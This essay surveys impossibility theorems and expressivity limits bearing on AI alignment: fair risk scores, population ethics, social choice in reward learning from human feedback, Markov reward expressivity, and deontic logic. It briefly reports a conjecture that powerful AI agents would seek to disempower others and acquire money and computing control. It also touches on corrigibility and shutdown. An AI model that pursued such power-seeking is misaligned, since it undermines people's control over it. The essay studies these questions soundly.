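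The results on interruption and on checking every possible agent are stronger evidence for the other side, because they concern all goals or all programs, and examples can't establish such claims. The defender can only reply that these results show what engineers can build or verify, not what corrigibility is. That reply is consistent, but it makes the completed analysis less useful. Suppose a team finishes its analysis and asks for an agent that anyone can prove safe for all time. If it then learns that no general test exists, it will have to return to the philosophy to decide what to ask for instead.

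The work on harm supports the view that philosophical analysis can be completed first better than the work on shutdown does. Philosophers had found pre-emption and the problem of failing to benefit by thinking about examples, and nobody has had to give up either definition of harm because of a theorem proved since 2022. Someone who had read that literature carefully could have written much of the causal definition in English first, but would still have needed an exact account of causation to complete it. The Halpern–Pearl definition of causation went through two revisions after it was first published in mathematical form.

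## Can requirements that each seem right contradict one another?

A conceptual analysis often ends with a list of requirements. A team working on fairness might decide, for example, that a risk score should mean the same thing whoever receives it, and that it should not raise more false alarms about one group than about another. The team can test and approve each requirement and still have a list that no possible rule satisfies. Checking the requirements one at a time won't reveal the conflict, but a proof can, because it covers every possible rule, including those nobody has thought of. Thornley's second theorem proves such a conflict for the off switch. Similar impossibility theorems exist for fairness, the value of populations and group decisions, which people had all discussed for far longer than shutdown.

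### Fair risk scores

Some American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such tool, COMPAS, was biased against black defendants. In Broward County, Florida, black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk rating. Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as their white counterparts to have a low-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because similar proportions of the black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

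Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right about the numbers. Take two groups of 1,000 defendants, with base rates of 50% and 20%, so that 500 people in the first group will reoffend and 200 in the second. A tool misses 20% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags as high risk do reoffend. In the first group it flags 400 reoffenders. For these to make up 80% of everyone it flags, it must also flag 100 of the 500 people who won't reoffend, a false-positive rate of 20%. In the second group it flags 160 reoffenders and 40 of the 800 others, a rate of 5%. Once the base rates and the other two percentages are fixed, the designers have no say in the matter. If p is the base rate, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders the tool misses, the false-positive rate is

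FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the ratings were equally reliable and the miss rates equal for both groups, then by the formula the false-positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. In fact, COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap.

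The designers could equalise the false-positive rates by letting the miss rates differ, but the tool would then miss 400 of the first group's 500 reoffenders. To bring that group's false-positive rate down to 5%, the tool can flag only 25 people who won't reoffend. If 80% of its flags are still to be correct, it can then flag only 100 people who will.

COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and a cut-off turns each score into a rating. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) found the same conflict in the scores themselves, so it does not depend on the cut-off. They required scores to be calibrated, which means, for example, that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend in each group. They also required reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend to have the same average score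 in both groups. They proved that a tool can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal.

The requirements conflict because calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If reoffenders average 0.7, everyone else must average 0.3 in a group with a base rate of 50%, but 0.075 in a group with a base rate of 20%. These two averages are equal only when reoffenders average 1 and everyone else 0. Even nearly meeting the three requirements is possible only with nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

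After these results, anyone asking whether COMPAS was biased had to say which kind of equality matters for a particular use, and why. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one, and Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". She also worked out how unequal error rates affect defendants. If a high-risk rating adds twelve months to a sentence, defendants who would not have reoffended serve an average of 2.4 extra months in the first of our two groups and 0.6 in the second. If a high-risk rating brings extra help instead, the first group benefits from the same error rates.

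The philosopher Brian Hedden went further in 2021 and argued that most of the statistical criteria are not requirements of fairness. He imagined a tool that scores each person by the true chance that her coin will land heads. In one room, half of the coins have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance, while every coin in another room has a 50% chance. The people whose coins land heads have an average score of 0.82 in the first room and 0.5 in the second. This difference violates one of the requirements of Kleinberg and colleagues even though the base rates are equal, yet it is hard to see how anyone in either room has been treated unfairly. Hedden kept calibration as a possible requirement and rejected the others, which would remove the contradiction. His argument was a thought experiment about a problem that came from the theorems.

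### More people with worse lives

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit used almost no mathematics to find a contradiction in ordinary beliefs about populations. Course notes from Pomona College (2021) illustrate his argument with small numbers. Population A has 100 people, each with a quality of life of 1. Population A+ has the same 100 people and 100 more at 0.4, whose lives are still worth living. A+ doesn't seem worse than A, since the extra people take nothing from the others. Population B has 200 people at 0.8. It has a higher total than A+ (160 versus 140), a higher average (0.8 versus 0.7) and no inequality, so it seems better than A+. If any two populations can be ranked, B must then be better than A, even though everyone in A is better off than anyone in B.

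Repeating this reasoning twenty times leads to about 105 million people with a quality of life just above 0.01. Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion" is the claim that some enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one in which everybody flourishes. Most people reject this claim but accept the steps that lead to it.

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, but Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, showed that this is not enough to restore consistency. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of their welfare, also has an implication that is harder to accept. It ranks 100 people at −10 together with 201,000 people at 0.01, a total of 1,010, above 100 people at 10, a total of 1,000. A person could accept lives barely worth living in place of excellent ones and still refuse to add a hundred lives of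 torment.

Arrhenius therefore replaced the disputed requirements with five weaker ones. If everyone in a perfectly equal population is better off than everyone in another population of the same size, the equal population is better. Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely tolerable ones can outweigh a slight loss to one person. A slight loss to one of the best-off people can be worth it if it brings enough worse-off people up to her new level. For some number of terrible lives, adding them is no better than adding any number of lives worth living. Finally, adding some population of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living. Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations meets all five, even if it leaves some of them unranked.

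Giving up transitivity, which would allow circular rankings, doesn't remove the difficulty. Arrhenius restated the results in terms of what people ought to choose, without assuming transitivity, and still found situations in which every available action is forbidden.

Economists have used several formal definitions of the Repugnant Conclusion, and Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that repugnance is more common than the earlier theorems suggested. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare, normally counts as avoiding the conclusion. But suppose 1,000 people already exist at a welfare level of −10. Adding 10 people at 100 raises the average to about −8.9, while adding 100,000 people at 1 raises it to about 0.9. The average view therefore prefers adding many people with low welfare to adding a few with high welfare. A definition that compares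 only whole populations, not additions to an existing one, misses this.

### Uncertain objectives

Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. Eckersley (2019) applied this theorem to AI in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so an AI with a utility function over populations must accept at least one of the six. This can matter long before an AI plans humanity's future, because software that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests already trades the length of some people's lives against the quality of others'.

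Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because a complete ranking learned this way must still break one of the requirements somewhere, even if nobody chose which one. Eckersley thought it irresponsible to build in any of the six conclusions while experts disagree so much, and proposed giving high-stakes systems uncertain objectives instead.

One version lets the system leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. For example, these three judgements form a circle: A+ is at least as good as A, B is better than A+, and A is better than B. If the system leaves only the third judgement open, the first two still imply that B is better than A, which contradicts the third judgement instead of leaving it open. Eckersley proved that the system has to leave at least two judgements open in any circle of this kind.

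The other version assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every ranking contradicts at least one of the three judgements, so their probabilities of being contradicted add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement has a probability of a third or more. In a circle of n judgements, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more. The system might then take the action most likely to be best if its probability is comfortably higher than the next action's, and otherwise ask a person.

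Neither version satisfies the original list. Arrhenius requires that certain populations be at least as good as others, and a system that leaves the comparison open does not meet that requirement. Eckersley considers this a lesser failure than ranking the populations the wrong way round, which is reasonable if the system can wait for advice. Leaving the comparison open is less helpful in an emergency, when doing nothing is also a choice that affects the population.

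Eckersley also conjectured that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if the others threaten a wide range of goals. He proved neither claim, and the second is doubtful. Money and control of computers are useful for most goals, so an agent that doesn't know which goal is right might still want them.

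### Learning from many people

Eckersley was less worried about Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting, because he thought some of its assumptions might not apply to AI. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. One assumption is that nobody can compare how strongly different people feel, and companies that train language models on human feedback are close to that situation. They typically show people two answers, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model to these choices so that preferred answers tend to get higher scores. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

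*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applied Arrow's theorem and a theorem by Amartya Sen to this process. Sen proved that no rule can, for every possible set of preferences, both follow any unanimous preference and let at least two people each decide some personal matter. His example involves a prude, a libertine and one copy of a risqué book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides whether he himself reads it, the libertine reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above the prude reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it, so the ranking is circular.

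In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) found a different kind of problem when they considered two requirements for a reward model. The first is that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model should rank it higher. The second is that if the majority's choices between pairs form a consistent ranking that the model can express, the model should produce that ranking.

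Standard training can break the majority requirement even when the model can give each answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that in that case training ranks answers by how often they win comparisons, like the voting method Borda count. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so training favours red, although three of the five people put blue first.

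In this idealised case, unanimous preferences are preserved. But a real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates each score from features of the answer. Ge and colleagues studied linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results, and proved that the usual training methods can then violate both requirements.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this can happen with a single person. Suppose she gives accuracy a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 0.1. Compared with answer b, answer a has 1 more unit of detail, while answer c has 0.01 less detail and 0.01 more accuracy. By her weights, a is worth 0.1 more than b and c is worth 0.009 more, so she prefers a to c and c to b. Training rewards a large gap between a and the other two answers, so if the overall size of the model's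 weights is limited, training puts nearly all the weight on detail. The model then wrongly ranks b above c, but this adds almost nothing to the training loss because b and c differ so little. With several people, no explicit limit is needed because their disagreements also keep the weights small.

The two requirements do not contradict each other. Ge and colleagues found a method that meets both by using unanimous and majority choices instead of minimising the usual training error. Their proof therefore exposed a fault in a common method but gave no reason to change the analysis. However, they also proved that no method can always respect unanimous preferences if it uses only majority results to choose a linear model.

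More flexible models have not solved the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks. Their counterexample has 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10, so a more flexible model can handle one example but fail on a larger one. They also treat written principles as the voters, since some companies train models on principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model could then prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and involve differences of the same size, linear models satisfy unanimity under suitable assumptions, but they can still violate the majority requirement.

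Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, allowed each answer's score to depart from the linear formula and calculated the smallest total correction that meets the requirements. Since nobody can calculate these corrections in advance for new answers, they also devised a way to train the formula itself to make fewer errors. On a set of real people's choices, the formula trained this way broke the requirements only 16% less often than one trained the standard way. They also found an incorrect value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, but the theorem still holds after the correction.

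A group's preferences may also be impossible for any reward model to represent. If three people rank three answers xyz, yzx and zxy, a majority prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out that no scores can reproduce such a cycle, even with a richer set of features. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, if people's rankings are random draws from a distribution that gives every ranking some chance. Real people agree more than that on many questions. Where they don't, one alternative is to train a model to vary its answers among x, y and z, which means giving up the idea that one answer must be best.

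### Did anyone need the proofs?

A defender of strict separation can say that people noticed several of these contradictions informally. Parfit made his argument in plain English, and economists did not publish a formal proof of a similar result until 1991. The example of the 2,000 defendants requires only counting. On this view, a patient analyst would have checked the list of requirements for consistency before handing it over.

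That is fair for Parfit, whose premises were everyday moral beliefs, but less convincing for risk scores. In ordinary language, ProPublica and Northpointe both wanted the tool to treat black and white defendants alike, and the conflict became visible only after each had chosen a quantity to measure. Even in population ethics, one could obviously escape the informal argument by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius needed a proof covering all possible rankings to show that people who accept it still face a contradiction. The defender could count such proofs as part of the analysis, but then the analyst would have to state the requirements exactly before finishing, which strict separation was supposed to make unnecessary.

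No theorem establishes which requirement to drop, so the philosophical work continues after the proof. Hedden's coins are one example. Another comes from population ethics, where a group of specialists agreed in a 2021 paper that a good theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Loose separation describes this history well, since people started with requirements they could defend informally and revisited them when they turned out to conflict.

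Some impossibility results also depend on details that look minor. Two of Arrhenius's requirements concern "slight" losses of welfare, and *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* shows that the results depend heavily on that word. A larger population can plausibly make up for a slight drop in everyone's welfare, but much less plausibly for a large drop. The proofs take many slight steps from excellent lives down to poor ones. If no finite number of slight steps connects the two, a view that gives excellent lives absolute priority over poor ones can meet all the requirements. Philosophers have since proved amended theorems about risky choices, where an action may lead to any of several populations, and these rule out the priority view without assuming that the steps exist.

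## Which values can a reward function or a logic of duty express?

Even if no theorem rules out a list of requirements, it may be impossible to state them in the language that engineers plan to use. People mostly use reward functions to train agents, and often use logics of obligation when they want machines to follow rules. Researchers have proved some limits on what these languages can express. Someone who finishes analysing a value before choosing a language may therefore end up with requirements that can't be expressed in it.

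### Treating two applicants alike

Reward functions are usually Markov, meaning that the reward at each step depends on the agent's current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) by asking which tasks a Markov reward function can express.

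Abel and colleagues imagined Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, an agent who learns only from the rewards she designs. Alice can describe her task in three ways. She can list the acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each state. She can rank some policies above others. Or she can rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A reward function expresses the task if the total reward from the starting state sorts the policies or trajectories as Alice did. The researchers proved that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward function can express.

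One of their examples is "always move in the same direction". Suppose a robot patrols a circular corridor, and its owner doesn't mind which way it goes as long as it never turns round. She wants a reward function that makes "always left" and "always right" both optimal from every state. If "always left" earns the highest possible total from every state, then going left is a best move in every state. By the same argument, so is going right. The robot can therefore choose either direction at every step and still be able to earn the highest remaining total. Since discounting makes later rewards matter less and less, a robot that keeps turning round forever earns as much as one that never turns.

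The argument depends on the words "from every state", but Abel and colleagues count only the total from the starting state. This allows an exception when the robot moves along a straight corridor. A robot that starts in the middle and goes left never visits the right half, so its owner can penalise turning back in each half separately.

Their other main example has no such loophole. In a version about fairness, an office deals alternately with applicants from two towns, and may be strict or lenient with each town. Either is acceptable provided that it treats both towns alike. Say that leniency towards the first town adds p to the long-run total and strictness adds q, while for the second town the amounts are r and s. The two fair policies earn p + r and q + s, and the two unfair ones earn p + s and q + r. Both pairs add up to p + q + r + s. If each fair policy earns 10, the unfair ones earn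 20 between them, so at least one of them earns 10 or more. No choice of rewards puts both fair policies above both unfair ones. (In the original, the agent has to act differently in two states, but the arithmetic is the same.)

"Treat like cases alike" is one of the oldest principles of fairness, and its English wording doesn't reveal this problem. For a chatbot, the limit matters less within one conversation, because the state normally includes everything said so far. It matters more when engineers score each conversation separately but want the system to treat two users alike.

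Abel and colleagues checked how common such tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies were less similar. They also found an efficient procedure for finite, fully known environments. Before any training, it either constructs a suitable reward function for a task or determines that none exists.

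The robot's owner can also avoid the problem by choosing one direction for the robot. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a reward function can make any single deterministic policy optimal, for instance by giving 1 for each left turn and 0 for each right turn. But she is then rewarding "go left" instead of "be consistent", which is harmless in a corridor but not on a road, where a car has to drive on whichever side other people use.

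### What a preference must be like

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences a Markov reward function can represent. They started with preferences over whole histories, which may have probabilities attached. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions are enough to give each history a utility. To break this utility into a reward for each step, we need a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. It says that if we put the same experience t before two histories, the strength of the preference between them changes by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the histories. The utility of a history that starts with t and continues with h is then

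u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for t. Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference meets all five conditions if and only if some reward function and discount of this kind represent it.

The office's preferences break the fifth condition. After being lenient with the first town, the office should prefer leniency towards the second, and after being strict, it should prefer strictness. The earlier experience reverses the preference, which multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can't do. Including the previous decision in the state fixes this, because the office can then earn a point whenever it treats an applicant as it treated the last one. Bowling and colleagues report that a richer state also resolves the original example. The concept of treating people alike doesn't change, but someone had to notice that it requires remembering the previous decision.

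Other goals violate the earlier conditions. Suppose a drone company wants as much profit as possible, provided that its average safety margin isn't negative. Plan A has a profit of 5 and a margin of 0, while plan B has a profit of 10 and a margin of −2. The company prefers A because B breaks the rule. Now suppose a coin toss decides between plan C, which has no profit and a margin of 2, and either A or B. The toss with A gives an average profit of 2.5 and an average margin of 1, while the toss with B gives 5 and 0. Both satisfy the rule, so the company prefers the toss with B, which has the higher average profit. This violates the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third one should not change which is preferred.

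The theorem doesn't show whether the company should change its goal or the language it uses to express that goal. A rule that lets extra safety on some flights offset danger on others may be a bad rule, or it may be a sensible way to manage risk. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, raise the same doubt about their own examples, asking whether some reasonable goals break the conditions or whether the goals that break them are unreasonable. Answering this takes ethics, but without the theorem, probably no one would have asked.

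Completeness is the most controversial condition. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can encode only goals that make any two options comparable. That excludes Thornley's preferential gaps between short and long lives. Cullen and colleagues could train agents towards such gaps only because they made the reward depend on each agent's earlier choices.

### The worst-off user, caution and abilities

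Skalse and Abate asked whether a reward function can rank all policies correctly, not just put the best one at the top. They chose this stricter test because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward function also has to rank the other policies correctly.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a chatbot, and an ethicist concludes that its makers should judge each policy by how much it benefits whichever user benefits less. A policy that gives each of them 5 is then better than one that gives Ana 10 and Ben nothing, or Ben 10 and Ana nothing. If a single reward function gives Ana's benefit a weight of a and Ben's a weight of b, the even policy earns 5a + 5b. This is more than 10a only if b is greater than a, and more than 10b only if a is greater than b, so no weights rank the even policy above both of the others. Other ways of combining the two benefits into a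 single reward function fail too, because Skalse and Abate proved that if any single reward function reproduces a ranking built from several rewards, some weighted sum of those rewards does as well. Apart from trivial cases, their result also means that no single reward function can express a rule that gives one goal strict priority over another, counts how many goals reach a minimum, or maximises one goal while keeping another above a minimum.

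Caution causes a different problem. A cautious person may prefer a certain benefit of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. A utility function over whole outcomes can express this by using square roots, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. But Skalse and Abate proved that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward function has totals that equal the square roots of another's totals for every possible history. Taking square roots keeps the ranking of histories but changes more than the zero point and unit, which are all that can differ between the totals of two Markov reward functions that rank all histories the same way. Roughly, this is because whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on how much the agent has already gained, which a Markov reward function can't take into account unless the state includes a running total.

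Some instructions concern what an agent could do. "You should always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep a way back, even if it never returns. In any one known environment, designers can list the places with no way back and penalise entering them. But Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward function expresses such an instruction in every environment, unless the instruction doesn't really depend on what is possible. For example, a robot may enter a room harmlessly in one building, but in another the door locks behind it and nobody can reach its off switch. If the robot's description of its state doesn't include the lock, the reward function gives the same reward for entering in both buildings. Corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues described it in 2015, includes preserving people's ability to correct the AI, so part of it is an instruction of this kind.

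### Other languages for goals

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 languages for stating a goal. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they determined whether the first language can express every ranking of policies that the second can, in every finite environment. Many of the languages differ in which rankings they can express.

Linear temporal logic, for instance, uses statements with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and scores a policy by the probability that the statement comes true. It can distinguish a policy that will eventually answer a user from one that never will. But it treats a chatbot with a one-in-a-million chance of answering each day as certain to answer, because the probability of n silent days, (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, shrinks to zero as n grows. A discounted reward function penalises the delay but can't express the sudden difference between a tiny daily chance and no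 chance. Temporal logic also makes each statement simply true or false, so when the policies and the environment are fully predictable, every policy scores 0 or 1 and three policies can't be ranked as good, better and best. Long-run average reward can rank them, but it ignores whatever happens only for a limited time. A system that does terrible harm for ten years and then behaves perfectly gets the same score as one that behaved perfectly throughout.

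A few of the 17 languages can express everything the ones below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise those few in general.

Researchers have also extended reward functions to suit particular values. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman considered "safety first", the principle that any increase in the probability of disaster is worse than any loss of ordinary benefit. This principle violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse a preference. They proved that such preferences need a reward with two parts, one for the probability of staying safe and one for the benefit if all goes well. The agent compares options by their benefit only when they are equally likely to be safe.

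The best policy in this setting still needs neither memory nor random choices, and is best from every starting state, which isn't guaranteed when engineers maximise one reward under a constraint on another. But an agent that puts safety first will choose a plan that is 99.91% safe and would cure one patient over a plan that is 99.90% safe and would cure a thousand. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only goals that can't be traded off, and that such goals may be uncommon. Anyone who wrote "safety first" in an analysis and didn't mean this has to go back and say how much safety is worth compared with other goals.

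We can also describe the fair office without giving it a memory if we use several reward functions. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of reward functions picks it out. For the office, one reward can measure leniency towards the first town minus leniency towards the second, and another the reverse, and we require both totals to be at least zero. With discounting, the two towns need slightly different weights. If the office doesn't act at random, only the fair policies pass. An office that tosses a coin for each applicant also passes, because it is equally lenient on average, even though it often treats the two towns differently.

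*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) suggests thinking of a reward as a piece of syntax whose meaning is a preference between ways of behaving. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same if they rank behaviour in the same way. A designer can easily change the meaning by accident. For example, a marathon runner might earn a point for every minute by which she beats the previous day's time, and lose nothing for getting slower. Her best policy would be to alternate slow and fast days for ever. If she also lost a point for every minute by which she got slower, the points would no longer distract her from her real goal.

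Abel and Ho leave open whether people should start with the syntax of a goal or with its meaning. Work on reinforcement learning has mostly started with rewards because they are easy to compute with. Starting with preferences would be closer to putting the philosophy first, but Abel and Ho think that the choice of which preferences to consider might then depend partly on how much computation they require and how long their descriptions are.

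### From scores to duties

Many moral ideas aren't about amounts. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) draws on philosophical work that separates good and bad from right and wrong. Good and bad come in degrees and have a neutral point between them, while right and wrong have no degrees and no neutral point. Suppose a chatbot's reward is 8 for telling a patient the truth, 6 for gently changing the subject and −5 for lying. We can tell from these numbers which reply is best, but not whether changing the subject is wrong or merely second best.

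Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss whether a response is fitting, which depends on the agent's reasons. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, and someone who donates to look good does not. The action and its results may be the same in both cases, and a reward function based only on those would then give both donors the same reward.

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that fixed rules fail in ambiguous or changing conditions and that a single reward hides conflicts between values. It proposes training agents to have stable dispositions, in part by learning from imperfect examples, but describes this as a starting point. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) combines a reward function, which represents the agent's mission, with a logical formula, which represents a norm the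 agent must obey while pursuing it. Designers then don't have to set a penalty for breaking the norm, but they do have to state it in a logic, and logics of duty have a well-known problem representing what people should do after they have done something wrong.

### Jones and his neighbours

Standard deontic logic adds one symbol, O, to ordinary logic. O p means "it ought to be that p", and it is true if p is true in every ideal world, meaning every possible world where everyone does what they should. It follows that if O p and O (p implies q) are both true, then O q is true. It also follows that O p and O (not p) are never both true.

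In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man whose neighbours need help. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming", his four sentences become:

| In English | In standard deontic logic |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. | O g |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | O(g → t) |
| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | ¬g → O ¬t |
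| He does not go. | ¬g |

Most people find these four sentences consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. But in the logic they lead to a contradiction. Jones ought to go, and it ought to be that his going implies his telling, so he ought to tell (O t). He doesn't go, and his not going implies a duty not to tell, so he ought not to tell (O ¬t). Both duties can't hold in this logic. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a machine that reasoned from these sentences could derive any duty.

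The formulas treat the two "if" sentences differently, so an obvious repair is to give them the same form. We could write the sentence about what Jones should do if he goes as g → O t. But in ordinary logic "if g, then anything" is true whenever g is false, so this formula already follows from ¬g. Alternatively, we could write the sentence about staying at home as O(¬g → ¬t). But Jones goes in every ideal world, so "if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell" is true in all of them, and the formula follows from O g. So does O(¬g → t), which gives the opposite instruction about telling. Either repair removes the contradiction by making one of the four sentences redundant, though Chisholm plainly meant each of them to add something.

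Duties like the one Jones has if he stays at home are called contrary-to-duty obligations, because they apply when someone has violated another duty. AI developers need them too. For example, an AI ought to keep its safety measures working, and if it has damaged one, it ought to say so.

### What the conditional logics ask of their users

Most logicians have responded by treating conditional obligation as a basic notion, written O(t | g) for "given that he goes, he ought to tell". Bengt Hansson's version, published in 1969, ranks all possible worlds, not just the ideal ones. O(t | g) is true if Jones tells in the best of the worlds where he goes. For Chisholm's story, we can rank going and telling first, then going without telling, then staying at home without telling, and last staying at home after telling. All four sentences are then true, and none is redundant.

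Users of this logic have to provide the whole ranking of worlds, including the order among the bad ones. They also lose a familiar kind of inference. From the facts that Jones stays at home and that he ought not to tell if he stays at home, they can no longer conclude that he ought not to tell. Without any condition, the logic implies that he ought to tell, because he does so in the best world of all. That is poor advice if he is staying at home, so someone has to decide which facts to put in the condition before using the logic.

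Adding time to the logic improves its results. Jones ought to go until the last train leaves, and after that the duty lapses. But anyone who uses this logic must accept that duties expire when people ignore them, and adding time doesn't help when the duties apply at the same moment. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot gave the example of a holiday cottage that must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. An owner who has a fence is breaking the first rule while the second applies.

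In 2002 José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a logic with two kinds of unconditional obligation, ideal and actual. In the example of Jones and his neighbours, Jones ideally ought to go and to tell them he is coming. His actual obligation depends on what is still open to him, so if it is settled that he won't go, he actually ought not to tell them. Anyone using the logic must therefore decide what counts as settled. If a firm decision is enough, an AI can change its other duties by resolving to disobey one instruction. If only physical impossibility is enough, Jones has no actual duty to keep quiet as long as he could still catch a train, even if he certainly won't. In 2017 Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen showed that one of the logic's formal conditions conflicted with the others, and suggested a repair.

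None of this clearly changed the concept of duty, since even before 1963 people knew what Jones should do. A defender of strict separation can say that the analysis was fine and the logic was too crude. But the English sentences leave open whether a person's own wrongdoing can give him new duties or only changes which of his existing duties we should ask about. Hansson's logic and Carmo and Jones's differ on this, so anyone who programs a machine with either adopts one of the answers.

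### Revising the logic and the ethics together

Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre made this back-and-forth into a method with LogiKEy, a framework they presented in 2020. They translate logics of duty into higher-order logic, a very expressive language that proof software such as Isabelle/HOL can handle. A user chooses a logic, writes a moral or legal theory in it, and adds test cases. The software then looks for proofs, contradictions and counterexamples, and the user can change the logic, the theory or both.

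One example from Benzmüller and his co-authors has the same structure as Chisholm's. European data protection law requires companies to process personal data lawfully and to erase any data processed unlawfully. Suppose a company has also agreed to keep a customer's data if it processes them lawfully, but then processes them unlawfully. Standard deontic logic produces a contradiction. Benzmüller and his co-authors responded by moving to logics with conditional obligation, which changed the formal language but not the legal duties or values being formalized.

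David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller applied the same approach to an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth that others had suggested as a way to limit what powerful AI systems do. Gewirth argued that an agent, meaning anyone who acts for a purpose, must regard that purpose as good, and so must value the freedom and well-being that every action requires. She must therefore claim a right to them. Her only ground for the claim is that she is an agent, so she must grant the same right to every other agent.

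Standard deontic logic can't express everything in this argument, which involves necessity, duty, statements about all agents, and a claim that each agent makes from her own point of view. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller therefore combined Carmo and Jones's logic with David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking. They also added a premise, roughly that if something ought to be so, it ought to be possible. With these additions, Isabelle/HOL verified that the conclusion follows from the premises. Philosophers who deny that needing freedom gives anyone grounds to claim a right to it can still reject a premise, but they can now identify which one.

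Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe their general method as a search for balance, in which people adjust a formalisation and their reading of the argument to each other until both seem acceptable. This amounts to joint development, but it is weaker evidence about moral concepts than it may seem, because Gewirth had completed his argument decades earlier and the formal version supports it.

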